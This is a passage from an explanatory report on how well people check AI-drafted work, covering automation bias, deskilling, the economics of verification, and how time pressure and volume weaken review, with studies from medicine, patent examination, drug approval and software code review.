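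Judging first also added about a minute to each case on average, or about a minute and a half when the researchers excluded physicians who hadn't followed the instructions. An extra minute on each of the office's 1,000 drafts would take one reviewer more than two working days.

### Reflection, explanations and warnings

In both groups, Everett's system made physicians reflect by setting out where they and the AI agreed and disagreed, listing evidence for and against each diagnosis, and inviting further discussion. The earlier trial of 50 physicians used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary chatbot and found no significant gain. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to the new design. That is plausible, but the two trials involved different physicians, and neither randomly assigned physicians to work with or without the reflection step.

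Explanations are a less promising remedy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing users the reasons for an AI's recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases trust in wrong advice. An explanation usually gives reasons for accepting the AI's answer. A reviewer who reads "refused because income is 1,850" has more reason to accept the refusal, but still hasn't seen the payslip needed to check that figure.

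The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, so the office could do more good by making evidence easier to reach. If the draft showed an image of the relevant payslip line beside the income figure, a reviewer could verify the figure in a few seconds.

Warnings about particular drafts can also help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training reviewed six cases alongside advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy score produced by three AI models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to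 13.9 points.

The physicians received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because it directs attention to particular cases. But it depends on other AI models, which may make the same mistakes as the drafting model. A green light on a wrong draft could leave the reviewer less alert than no light. Half of the cases in the trial contained errors, but at an error rate of 4%, most red lights could be false alarms.

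### Loss of skill

Every remedy depends on reviewers who can do the task without AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues that raised doubts about how long reviewers keep that ability. The researchers studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, comparing examinations done without AI before and after their clinics began using AI to highlight suspicious growths. The share of these examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

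The observational study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so a change in patients or working conditions could explain some or all of the fall. AI may have eroded the doctors' skill, but the study does not prove that it did.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations, some before they had AI, some while they used it, and some after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

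| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once they lost it, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. The analysis accounted for differences between individual doctors but not between their patients.

This result weakens the case for skill loss but doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is consistent with a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues reported. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase. The trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout, and the inexperienced doctors' many months of practice during the trial could have masked some loss of skill.

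AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures when working independently. That study was also observational and covered only six endoscopists.

The evidence from colonoscopy may understate the risk for office work. An endoscopist using AI still steers the camera and examines the bowel, and so keeps practising those skills. A caseworker who receives a finished decision no longer has to find the relevant rules or work out the award. In Spatola's experiments, people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, which is consistent with this concern, but the experiments don't measure what happens to caseworkers over several years.

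The benefits office would probably notice the problem first among its new recruits. A reviewer who decided claims for ten years before the AI arrived knows that regulation 40 makes an exception for carers. A recruit who has only approved the AI's drafts learns the rules that the drafts mention, and may never come across regulation 40 if the AI regularly leaves it out. Deciding one claim a day from the file alone would keep both in practice, but each has only 20 spare minutes a day.

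## What verification costs and when it stops paying

Every minute a reviewer spends on a draft costs money, and when errors are rare enough, a check costs more than it saves. A check pays for itself when

error rate × detection rate × loss per escaped error > cost of the check.

Suppose reviewers' time costs the benefits office $45 an hour, so the standard eight-minute check costs $6. An escaped error costs $2,000 on average, counting both the office's extra work and the harm to the claimant. At an error rate of 4% and a detection rate of 70%, checking a draft prevents an average loss of

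0.04 × 0.70 × $2,000 = $56,

which is more than nine times the cost of the check.

If the supplier improves the system until only 0.2% of drafts contain a serious error, the same check still costs $6 but prevents an average loss of only $2.80. At any error rate below about 0.43%, the office would save money by sending the drafts out unchecked.

The office can also issue far more decisions once it no longer needs reviewers. If volume rises to 20,000 unchecked drafts a day, the office issues 40 wrong decisions instead of 12, even though each claimant's chance of receiving one has fallen from 1.2% to 0.2%. Checking every draft would take 400 reviewers and cost $120,000 a day, but it would prevent only $56,000 in losses.

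Whether this is an improvement depends on what the extra 19,000 decisions replaced. If caseworkers used to make them and got 5% wrong, the AI prevents more than 900 errors a day. But if the office used to recalculate each award yearly and now does so monthly, nobody made most of these decisions before, so the additional errors are new harm.

### Applying the rule

The office can apply the rule without knowing its error rate, because the error rate times the detection rate is the share of drafts that reviewers correct, which the office already records. Reviewers correct 28 of every 1,000 drafts, and 0.028 × $2,000 gives the same $56.

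A low number of corrections is harder to interpret. Finding 1.4 corrections per 1,000 drafts could mean an error rate of 0.2% with 70% of errors caught, or an error rate of 4% with 3.5% caught. Either way, the check costs more than it saves. The office could reasonably drop it in the first case, but in the second it needs a better check, because almost 39 wrong decisions a day are getting through.

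An average error rate can also hide a group of drafts with a much higher rate. Suppose two of the 1,000 drafts each day contain errors, a rate of 0.2%, and one of the two is usually among the 30 claims from carers. The error rate for carers is then 3.3%, and checking one of their drafts prevents an average loss of about $47. The office could stop checking most drafts and still profit from checking these 30.

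The office can also use the rule to decide how long a check should take. At a 4% error rate, the eighth minute prevents an average loss of $3.90 per draft and costs 75 cents. On the office's detection curve, each extra minute saves more than it costs until about 18.5 minutes, when reviewers catch 94% of errors. The office would therefore gain by more than doubling its reviewing staff. At a 0.2% error rate, even the first minute prevents a loss of only 56 cents, less than the 75 cents it costs, so shortening the check would not make it worthwhile.

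These results depend on the $2,000 figure. If managers counted only the office's own costs, say $500 for handling an appeal, they would stop checking once the error rate fell below 1.7%, and claimants would bear the rest of the loss.

### When the worker decides how much to check

An institution can decide that a check is worthwhile, but the person doing the work decides how much effort to put into it. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model this choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. If the check finds an error, the worker redoes the task by hand. The worker picks the option with the best balance of success and effort.

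The institution may prefer a different option from the worker because it has more at stake. In the paper's default example, the worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 or loses 12. The institution also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort. The worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and the AI gets 65% right.

A hypothetical worker has an execution efficiency of 0.8 and cannot detect the AI's errors. Doing a task by hand takes 1 unit of effort, while using the AI takes none.

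| | By hand | AI unchecked, 65% accurate | AI unchecked, 70% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the worker | 3.5 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Value to the institution | 7.2 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

When the AI is 65% accurate, the worker does the task by hand. If its accuracy rises to 70%, the worker does better by delegating, but the value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 6.2. The worker saves one unit of effort and loses 0.7 from a somewhat higher risk of failure. The institution loses 1.3 from the same risk and saves only 0.3 in effort. With these values, the worker switches once the AI is about 68% accurate, but the institution doesn't recover its original value until the AI reaches about 74%.

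The switch is abrupt because the worker's payoff changes in proportion to the share of tasks delegated. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating all of them. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which delegation becomes less worthwhile as the worker does more of it. Some workers then delegated only part of their tasks, but the overall pattern stayed the same. In a real office, reviewers with different abilities would switch at different times, so the office average could change gradually even if each person switched suddenly.

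A worker who can detect errors may choose to delegate and check. In the model's example, this ability ranges from 0 to 1. With a 65% accurate AI, the same worker does everything by hand until the ability reaches about 0.35, then gives every task to the AI and checks the results. At that point the worker catches about 35% of the AI's errors, and the value to the institution falls from 7.2 to 7.0. At an ability of 1, the worker catches 61% of the errors and gets 81% of tasks right, better than either the worker or the AI alone, and the value rises to 8.8. A little training in checking could therefore make results slightly worse if it leads people to delegate before they can check well.

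Reviewers in the benefits office can't choose to work by hand, because the system drafts every decision, so they choose only how hard to check. In the model, the reward for checking shrinks as the AI improves, since there are fewer errors to find. With the default values, even a worker with an ability of 1 stops checking once the AI is about 95% accurate. The institution would still benefit from some checking until the AI was about 99% accurate, and this gap can appear even if the worker is neither lazy nor biased.

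These thresholds depend on invented stakes, so they don't predict when real reviewers will stop checking. But the model shows why an office can't assume its reviewers will check as much as it wants. Huang and colleagues find that paying workers for observable checking makes more of them check. However, such a payment rewards effort, and a reviewer who leaves the payslip open for eight minutes without reading it would also look diligent.

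### A calibration from radiology

Huang and colleagues also show how to estimate the model's values from real data. They used records of clinicians reading chest X-rays with and without AI, and calculated the figures for one clinician and 38 cases. They counted a reading as correct only if it matched the experts' labels for all 14 conditions.

| | Cases correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 172.5 |
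| AI alone | 14 of 38 (36.8%) | Negligible |
| Clinician with AI | 15 of 38 (39.5%) | 116.8 |

In the model, a clinician with AI starts from the AI's answer and corrects the errors they detect. To get from 14 correct cases to 15, the clinician must have detected about 9% of the AI's errors. The modelled clinician also spends most of the time in the AI condition on checking, which takes about 62% as long as reading the X-ray without AI.

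The 9% estimate depends on a single case. One more correct reading would have raised it to about 19%, and one fewer would have reduced it to zero. It also assumes that the clinician never replaced a correct AI answer with a wrong one. If the clinician did, they caught more errors than estimated. Huang and colleagues warn that the exercise "illustrates applicability rather than identification", meaning that it shows how to fit the model to data but doesn't establish what caused the results.

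### Cao's threshold and four stages

Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, applies a similar rule to whole professions. Cao's concern is whether journals, courts and platforms can still afford to distinguish work based on years of human learning from work that a machine produced cheaply. Inspection is worthwhile when

verification ability × quality gap ≥ cost of inspection.

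Verification ability runs from 0, when inspection cannot tell machine-made work from careful human work, to 1, when it always can. If an inspection costs $60 and the quality gap, or difference in value between the two, is $300, inspection pays only when verification ability is at least 0.2. Cao argues that generative AI lowers this ability because machine-made work increasingly looks like careful human work, so evaluators have to inspect more deeply.

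This formula has no error rate. Cao's full model accounts for the mix of good and bad work, but the simpler version leaves it out to make fields easier to compare. A benefits office could not use the simpler version to decide when to stop checking, because that decision depends mostly on how rare errors are. The office also already knows that a machine wrote every draft, so it needs to find out whether a draft is correct rather than who or what produced it.

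Cao sorts fields into four stages according to how far verification has eroded:

| Stage | Field | Cao's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verification is intact | Clinical medicine | Clinicians still review AI-written summaries |
| 2. Sanctions maintain it | Legal practice | Courts punish lawyers who file invented citations |
| 3. Volume overwhelms it | Academic publishing, software security | At least 50 of 300 papers examined from a 2026 machine-learning conference contained invented citations that expert reviewers had missed |
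| 4. Rewards ignore the source | Content platforms | YouTube says that disclosing AI content does not limit its reach or earnings |

The evidence for the second stage shows that penalties exist. Cao goes further, saying that lawyers now check AI-written briefs because the penalties for skipping the check outweigh the effort of doing it. Some evidently still don't check, as in the Mississippi case that a judge had to pause. Penalties may still have made most lawyers more careful, but court records can't show this, because only the failures become public.

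The first stage is the least secure. Cao classifies clinical verification as intact because the stakes are high and, in three studies of medical summaries and discharge documents, clinicians still review the AI's work. This evidence shows that hospitals have kept the review step but doesn't measure how many errors it catches. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the serious errors in AI-drafted messages.

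High stakes can make a check worth keeping even when it is weak. Suppose 4% of a clinic's drafts contain a serious error, physicians catch a third of these errors, and each one they miss costs $20,000. Checking a draft prevents an average loss of about $267, so the clinic has good reason to continue, yet two-thirds of the errors still reach patients. A field can therefore pass Cao's test by a wide margin while its reviewers miss most errors.

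Biro's small experiment shows that requiring a review is poor evidence that the review works. It concerned messages rather than summaries, so it doesn't prove that clinical checks generally fail. Cao expects trouble later if AI takes over the junior work that future experts learn from.

### What it costs to edit a medical message

Patient messages also provide some of the most detailed evidence on how much work an AI draft leaves for the person who approves it. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) drew on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large American hospital system. They trained models on about 144,000 of these and tested the drafts on sets of 100 to 300 messages.

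The researchers used a language model to look for each sentence of a clinician's written reply in the AI's draft. Nobody in the study edited a draft. Sentences with no match counted as text the clinician would have to add, and unmatched parts of the draft counted as text to delete. The researchers combined the two measures into a score, which they interpret as the share of editing that the draft would save. The language model's judgments matched those of human experts 96% of the time.

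The best commercial system, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, would have saved 26% of the editing. A small model that the researchers trained would have saved 25%. A clinician using Gemini's draft would have kept only about a fifth of it and had to write more than half of the final reply.

Those results come from 100 partly synthetic messages, because the researchers did not send real patient messages to commercial systems. On 300 real messages, the small models they ran on the hospital's own data saved an average of 9% to 14%, depending on how the researchers adapted them.

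Much of this editing would not have corrected errors. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, it saved only 24%. Two competent clinicians may give different advice or phrase it differently, and the scoring method counts every difference from the chosen reply as an edit. A busy clinician might accept a good draft even if they would have written it differently, so the study probably overstates how much clinicians would edit.

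Some of the differences do matter to patients. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. The same models offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with 34% for clinicians. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman with constant nausea who was taking an acid reflux drug. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require a change in diet. A physician asked whether she could be pregnant. To fix a draft like this, the physician has to think of the question the AI left out, which takes more than editing.

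Dartmouth also reports that physicians may spend longer editing a reply than writing one, but the researchers have not yet measured editing time. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says physicians he works with save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that drafts will help substantially only when physicians have to edit less than 30% of the text, and says that editing 75% could take longer than starting from scratch.

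His upper figure is plausible because a physician has to read and check the whole draft before rewriting part of it. If reading and checking take a quarter as long as writing a reply, and rewriting time is proportional to the amount of text replaced, a draft that needs 75% rewriting saves no time. Seegmiller and colleagues cite three earlier evaluations that suggest drafts saved clinicians very little time.

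An institution should count time spent editing separately from time spent checking. A physician who softens the tone of a message has spent time without removing an error. If a hospital counted all editing time as a cost of verification, it might conclude that verification was too expensive when it was mostly paying for changes in style.

### The gap between what AI can do and what people can check

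The break-even rule takes the cost of a check as given. Catalini and colleagues try to explain what determines it:

cost to verify = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes for an error to become apparent. A programmer may learn of an error in milliseconds, when the code fails to compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a decision was sound. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often see that something will go wrong without waiting. But experts also charge more, and if a reviewer with twice the experience earns more than twice the wage, the check becomes more expensive.

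Catalini and colleagues compare this cost with the cost of automating the same task, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow. Their "measurability gap" is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, divided as follows:

| | Cheap to automate | Too costly to automate |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable to verify | 45 | 25 |
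| Too costly to verify | 15 | 15 |

AI can do 60 of these 100 tasks cheaply and people can afford to verify 70, so the gap is minus 10 percentage points. But for 15 tasks, an employer could save money by using AI and couldn't afford to check the output, so a negative gap doesn't mean that every task is safe. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this and call those tasks the "runaway risk zone", which they identify as the real source of danger.

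They expect this zone to grow, partly because AI is taking over the routine work that gives people experience. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at a level proportional to the time people spend on routine work and deliberate practice. If automation halves the routine work and nobody practises instead, experience eventually halves and the cost of verification doubles. This fits the worry about the benefits office's new recruits, but the colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether people lose skill that quickly.

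The prediction also depends on how the model defines verification. In the model, computing power lowers the cost of automation but does not appear in the formula for verification. Once software can perform a check, such as running a test on a program, Catalini and colleagues reclassify that check as ordinary execution. Human verification looks like a bottleneck partly because the model leaves out the checks that software can do. OpenAI's code reviewer improved once it could run the program, which suggests that computing power can make some checks cheaper and better.

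Their formula measures how long someone remains responsible for an undiscovered error. The main burden on a benefits reviewer is working time, eight minutes per file, which the formula largely leaves out. It is more useful for comparing kinds of error. A reviewer can find a misread income at once by opening the payslip. If the payslip is missing, the office may have to wait until the end of the year to compare the claim with tax records.

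### Making checks cheaper

Better records can shorten that delay. Catalini and colleagues recommend keeping audit trails, reports of past failures and archives of outcomes, so that a reviewer can settle a question quickly. The benefits office could also speed up its reviews by obtaining monthly earnings data from the tax authority before deciding a claim. The reviewer could then check an income figure against that data even when the claimant had sent no payslip.

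Drafts can also be made easier to check. Seegmiller and colleagues found that models wrote more useful replies when the researchers told them which elements a good reply might contain or trained them on those elements. Models trained this way asked about symptoms in 29% of replies, up from 2%. The researchers also suggest prompting clinicians to consider a type of content, such as a follow-up question, instead of drafting it for them. In the benefits office, the system might prompt the reviewer to record whether the claimant cares for a relative, without suggesting an answer. This would add a little time to every file, but would avoid giving the reviewer a wrong answer to accept.

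Software checks remain worthwhile long after human review has stopped paying. Suppose a program that looks up cited regulations costs one cent per draft and catches only 1% of serious errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, it prevents an average loss of four cents per draft. Cao recommends similar tools for checking citations in academic papers, as well as inspecting samples of work and setting aside time for reviewers to verify sources.

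A faster human check could also change the decision about the 20,000 daily drafts. At an error rate of 0.2%, a check that catches 70% of errors pays only if it costs less than $2.80 per draft, which buys about 3.7 minutes of a reviewer's time. Suppose that putting the relevant line of the payslip beside each income figure let reviewers catch the same 70% in 3.5 minutes. Checking every draft would then cost $52,500 a day and prevent $56,000 in losses, and escaped errors would fall from 40 a day back to 12. The office would need about 167 reviewers, each checking 120 drafts a day and finding an average of one error every six days.

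## How time pressure and volume weaken a check

Suppose the benefits office doubles its output to 2,000 drafts a day but keeps its 20 reviewers. Their 8,400 minutes now allow 4.2 minutes per draft, and on the office's curve the detection rate falls from 70% to about 47%. The office has

2,000 × 0.04 × 0.533 = 43 escaped errors a day,

up from 12. If reviewers could still catch 70% of errors, doubling the volume would only have raised the number to 24. The other 19 escape because each draft gets a shorter check.

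This would look like progress in the office's records. Reviewers would seem more productive because corrections rise from 28 to 37 a day, and the AI would seem more accurate because corrections fall from 28 to 19 per 1,000 drafts. The figure of 4.2 minutes per draft is also too high, because the 37 corrections, at 15 minutes each, take more than nine hours of the same 8,400 minutes of staff time.

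### Queue, skim or skip

Overloaded reviewers can keep spending eight minutes on each draft and let the rest wait, spend less time on every draft, or approve some without reading them.

| Response | Drafts checked a day | Minutes each | Escaped errors a day | Drafts waiting after 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 1,050 | 8 | 13 | 19,000 |
| Skim | 2,000 | 4.2 | 43 | 0 |
| Skip at random | 1,050 | 8 | 51 | 0 |

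Skipping a draft lets through more errors than skimming it, because reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of a check.

Queuing keeps the check accurate but makes claimants wait. After 20 working days, the backlog is about 18 days' work. If volume then fell back to 1,000 drafts a day, reviewers could clear only 50 backlogged drafts a day, so they would need another 380 working days, or about a year and a half, to catch up.

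Managers can see a queue, and claimants will complain about it. But if records show only who approved a draft, managers cannot tell from them whether the reviewer read it carefully, skimmed it or skipped it. An office that has a target for waiting times but does not measure missed errors will therefore tend to skim drafts rather than let them queue.

Tate and Yang's *'Like drinking from a firehose'* describes this imbalance in ordinary office work, based partly on a panel discussion they held with people from industry. Someone with a chatbot can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, and an expert needs hours to correct it. They write that reviewers sometimes "let it go" because they can't keep up. Their evidence is anecdotal, but researchers had measured the effect of tight time limits on reviewers well before generative AI.

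### Patent examiners with fewer hours

The US Patent Office gives its examiners a set number of hours for each application and cuts that number at each promotion. For applications in artificial intelligence, an examiner gets 45.1 hours at pay grade GS-7 and 23.4 at GS-14. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) treated these promotions as a natural experiment, following individual examiners through 1.4 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, so examiners should not have received better inventions after a promotion.

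As patent examiners moved up from GS-7 to GS-14, the share of applications they granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as many hours to review each application as those at GS-7, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points.

The extra decisions were grants because the law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason to refuse must grant the patent. Similarly, the AI's draft goes out unless benefits reviewers find something wrong with it.

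Examiners with less time also supplied a smaller share of the earlier patents and publications cited against applications, and based a smaller share of their rejections on obviousness. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner often has to combine several earlier documents, which takes longer than finding one that describes the whole invention. Hurried benefits reviewers might likewise keep comparing the income with the payslip but stop reading documents the draft didn't use. The office's formula treats all errors as equally hard to find, so it can't show that claimants such as the woman with the disabled mother would lose more than others.

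Besides cutting patent examiners' time, the last two promotions let them sign off more of their own work, so weaker supervision could explain part of the increase in the grant rate. But the rate also jumped when examiners were promoted from GS-12 to GS-13, which cut their time without loosening supervision. Growing experience is an unlikely cause, because examiners who stayed long enough at one of the higher grades began to grant fewer patents.

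It is less certain that the extra patents were mistakes. Frakes and Wasserman assume that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. In support, they found that owners were less likely to renew patents granted by examiners given less time, which suggests that those patents were worth less. The citation evidence is weaker, since patents granted at GS-14 did not receive significantly fewer citations than those granted at GS-7.

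### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed new drugs under deadlines it agreed to with drug makers in return for fees. By 2008, it promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. The deadlines helped cut the average review time from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

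In March 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that 14% of drugs approved shortly before their deadline later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant either withdrawal from the market or a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label.

The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton also said that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. If so, approval near the deadline would hardly distinguish a minority of rushed reviews from the rest.

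Carpenter later admitted that his team had left out four or five black box warnings, but said that the FDA's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives his corrected figures, in which 15% of 88 drugs approved near the deadline (about 13) had severe problems, compared with 5% of 226 others (about 11). Reclassifying a few drugs reduced the ratio between the two rates from almost 5:1 to 3:1.

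A drug with unclear risks may take longer to review, making it more likely to reach its deadline. In that case, the unclear risks would explain both the approval near the deadline and the later safety problem.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided part of this difficulty by studying dates unrelated to any particular application. Regulators in the United States, Europe and East Asia approve more drugs in December than in any other month, and more at the end of a month than earlier in it. Approvals rise in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries studied. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had more reported adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the difference was larger in especially busy Decembers.

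December's drugs did not seem harder to review, at least judging by their chemical or functional novelty, and drug makers had not timed their American applications to produce the surge. But reported adverse effects are a rough measure of safety, because many go unreported and popular drugs attract more reports. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that faster approval could benefit patients if regulators are usually too cautious, but they see no case for relaxing the standard only at the end of the month or year. They cite two studies that question the original findings about the FDA's formal deadlines, so their own results are the better evidence that rushing weakens review.

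### AI advice under time limits

Experiments have also tested whether people rely more on AI when they are short of time. *Offloading Score* (2026) takes it as settled that they do, citing seven earlier studies, and uses this finding to test a new measure of reliance. In its experiment, 20 people had one hour to build a web application with any AI tools they liked, and 20 others had four hours. By the paper's reasoning, a valid measure should give the one-hour group a higher average score.

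The effect of time pressure can be modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants assessed pathology cases with AI advice, both with and without time pressure. Their average reliance on the advice rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under pressure, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it fully).

Greater reliance can also improve results. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an experiment in which people compared faces with help from a simulated recognition system. They followed the system most under the tightest time limit, which was also when it improved their accuracy most. Time pressure did not make them significantly more likely to accept the system's mistakes, but the system made so few that an increase could have gone undetected.

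Someone in a hurry can sensibly follow a system that is usually right, but a check is useful only when the system is wrong. A benefits reviewer who approved every draft unread would make the right decision 96% of the time and catch no errors.

### Cigna's batch denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim that a system called PxDx had marked for denial. Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026) takes this figure from an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica. The doctors approved denials in batches of 50 without looking at individual clinical records, and internal scorecards tracked how many batches they completed each month.

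At 1.2 seconds per case, a batch of 50 takes one minute. On the benefits office's curve, a reviewer working at that speed would catch 0.3% of errors, but only if they looked at the file. Cigna's doctors could not have verified a denial without the patient's records, however long they spent on it.

Cigna has rejected this account. It has said that the software only matches codes on claims and does not use AI, and that the reviews deny nobody care because they happen after treatment. But a patient whose claim is denied after treatment may still have to pay the bill. If the software only applies a simple rule correctly, a doctor's signature may add little, but then the insurer shouldn't present the signature as a medical review.

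### Invented citations and false bug reports

Academic reviewers also have more material to review. At least 50 of the 300 papers examined in Cao's third stage contained invented citations. The papers with these citations were submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, and three to five experts had reviewed each one without noticing the invented citations.

These reviewers can't have been checking references much. If each of four reviewers had an independent 50% chance of spotting an invented citation, only one faulty paper in 16 would get past all of them. For 50 to get through, 800 papers would have had to be faulty, but there were only 300.

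Cao argues that reviewers could in principle look up every reference, but that there are too many papers for them to do so. The custom of not looking up references may matter as much as volume. The people who reviewed South Africa's draft AI policy had only one document to review, and they didn't look up its 67 references either.

An institution can't always control how much material it receives to check. The cURL project, which maintains a widely used free program for transferring data, invites outsiders to report security flaws and has paid rewards for valid reports. Cao writes that AI-generated reports made up about 20% of submissions in 2025, and that the share of all reports that were valid fell to about 5%. The maintainer considered dropping the rewards.

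When 5% of reports are valid, the project has to assess 20 to find one real flaw. The known AI reports can't account for most of the problem. Even if none of them were valid, only about 6% of the remaining reports were. Either people also sent many poor reports written without AI, or the project failed to recognise some that used it.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides one of the most detailed records of a check under growing load. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before merging it into the main code.

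| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. As a result, changes waited longer, and reviewers skimmed some and skipped others. Among changes that received written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours from start to finish at the worst point, compared with about 63 hours before the increase. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. By the end, almost a third of changes had no human review.

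Overload doesn't explain all of this. The company chose to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, and a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully. He and colleagues also note that the company was unusually favourable to AI and gave its developers tools without spending limits, so other firms may not see such a large increase in output.

Public code shows a similar decline in attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. Among changes with no trace of AI use, the share reviewed by another person stayed at about 80%. But by June 2026 reviewers were writing fewer than half as many comments per 1,000 lines on these changes as in early 2024. For changes with traces of AI use, the rate had fallen to 36% of its earlier level.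 An organisation that tracked only whether someone had reviewed a change would have missed most of this decline. Some of the decline may be harmless, for example if AI reviewers now raise the simple points first.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people produced with AI in open-source projects were closed without explicit review. Among these AI-assisted pull requests, those from developers with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

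### What flat revert rates show

The company's measures of quality changed little. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, but this share is a weak measure of quality because a more lenient review lets more bad changes through.

He and colleagues interpret the revert figures as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The benefits office example shows how strong such evidence is. Suppose claimants successfully appeal one in ten wrong decisions. When the office doubles its volume, wrong decisions rise from 1.2% to 2.1% of the total, so successful appeals should rise from 0.12% to 0.21% of all decisions. The rate would stay at 0.12% only if claimants overturned about 6% of wrong decisions instead of 10%. A flat rate is therefore evidence against a large increase in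 errors, unless errors have become harder to find or slower to appear.

Both are possible in software. Developers find some faults by reading code, and at this company they were reading less of it. Other faults take months to cause trouble, and the company's output grew fastest near the end of the study.

Developers can also repair a fault without reverting the change that caused it. At April 2026 usage levels, He and colleagues estimate, AI had increased bug-fix pull requests per developer 2.6-fold and all pull requests per developer 1.8-fold. They can't tell whether the fixes dealt with old faults or new ones. Developers opened more bug-fix pull requests in the week after an AI-written change than in the week after other changes, but they also opened more pull requests for new features, by nearly the same margin, so they may just have been busier.

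More encouragingly, the rate may have stayed flat because the AI reviewers successfully replaced the human ones, or because human review never prevented many reverts. Someone would have to closely examine a sample of the unreviewed changes to distinguish these explanations from hidden errors.

Appeals have the same limitation as reverts. Economy for Everyone cites figures for Medicare Advantage, private health plans mainly for older Americans. Patients appealed 11.5% of refusals to authorise treatment and won 80.7% of those appeals. Successful appeals overturned about 9% of all refusals, but nobody tested the 88.5% that patients didn't appeal. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate among unchallenged refusals may be well below 80.7%, but the appeal figures can't show by how much.

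### Giving reviewers more time

With 40 reviewers, the benefits office could again spend eight minutes on each of its 2,000 drafts. The 20 extra reviewers would cost $6,300 a day and prevent about 19 escaped errors, worth about $37,000 at $2,000 each. Twenty-four errors would still escape each day, because the office would be making twice as many decisions.

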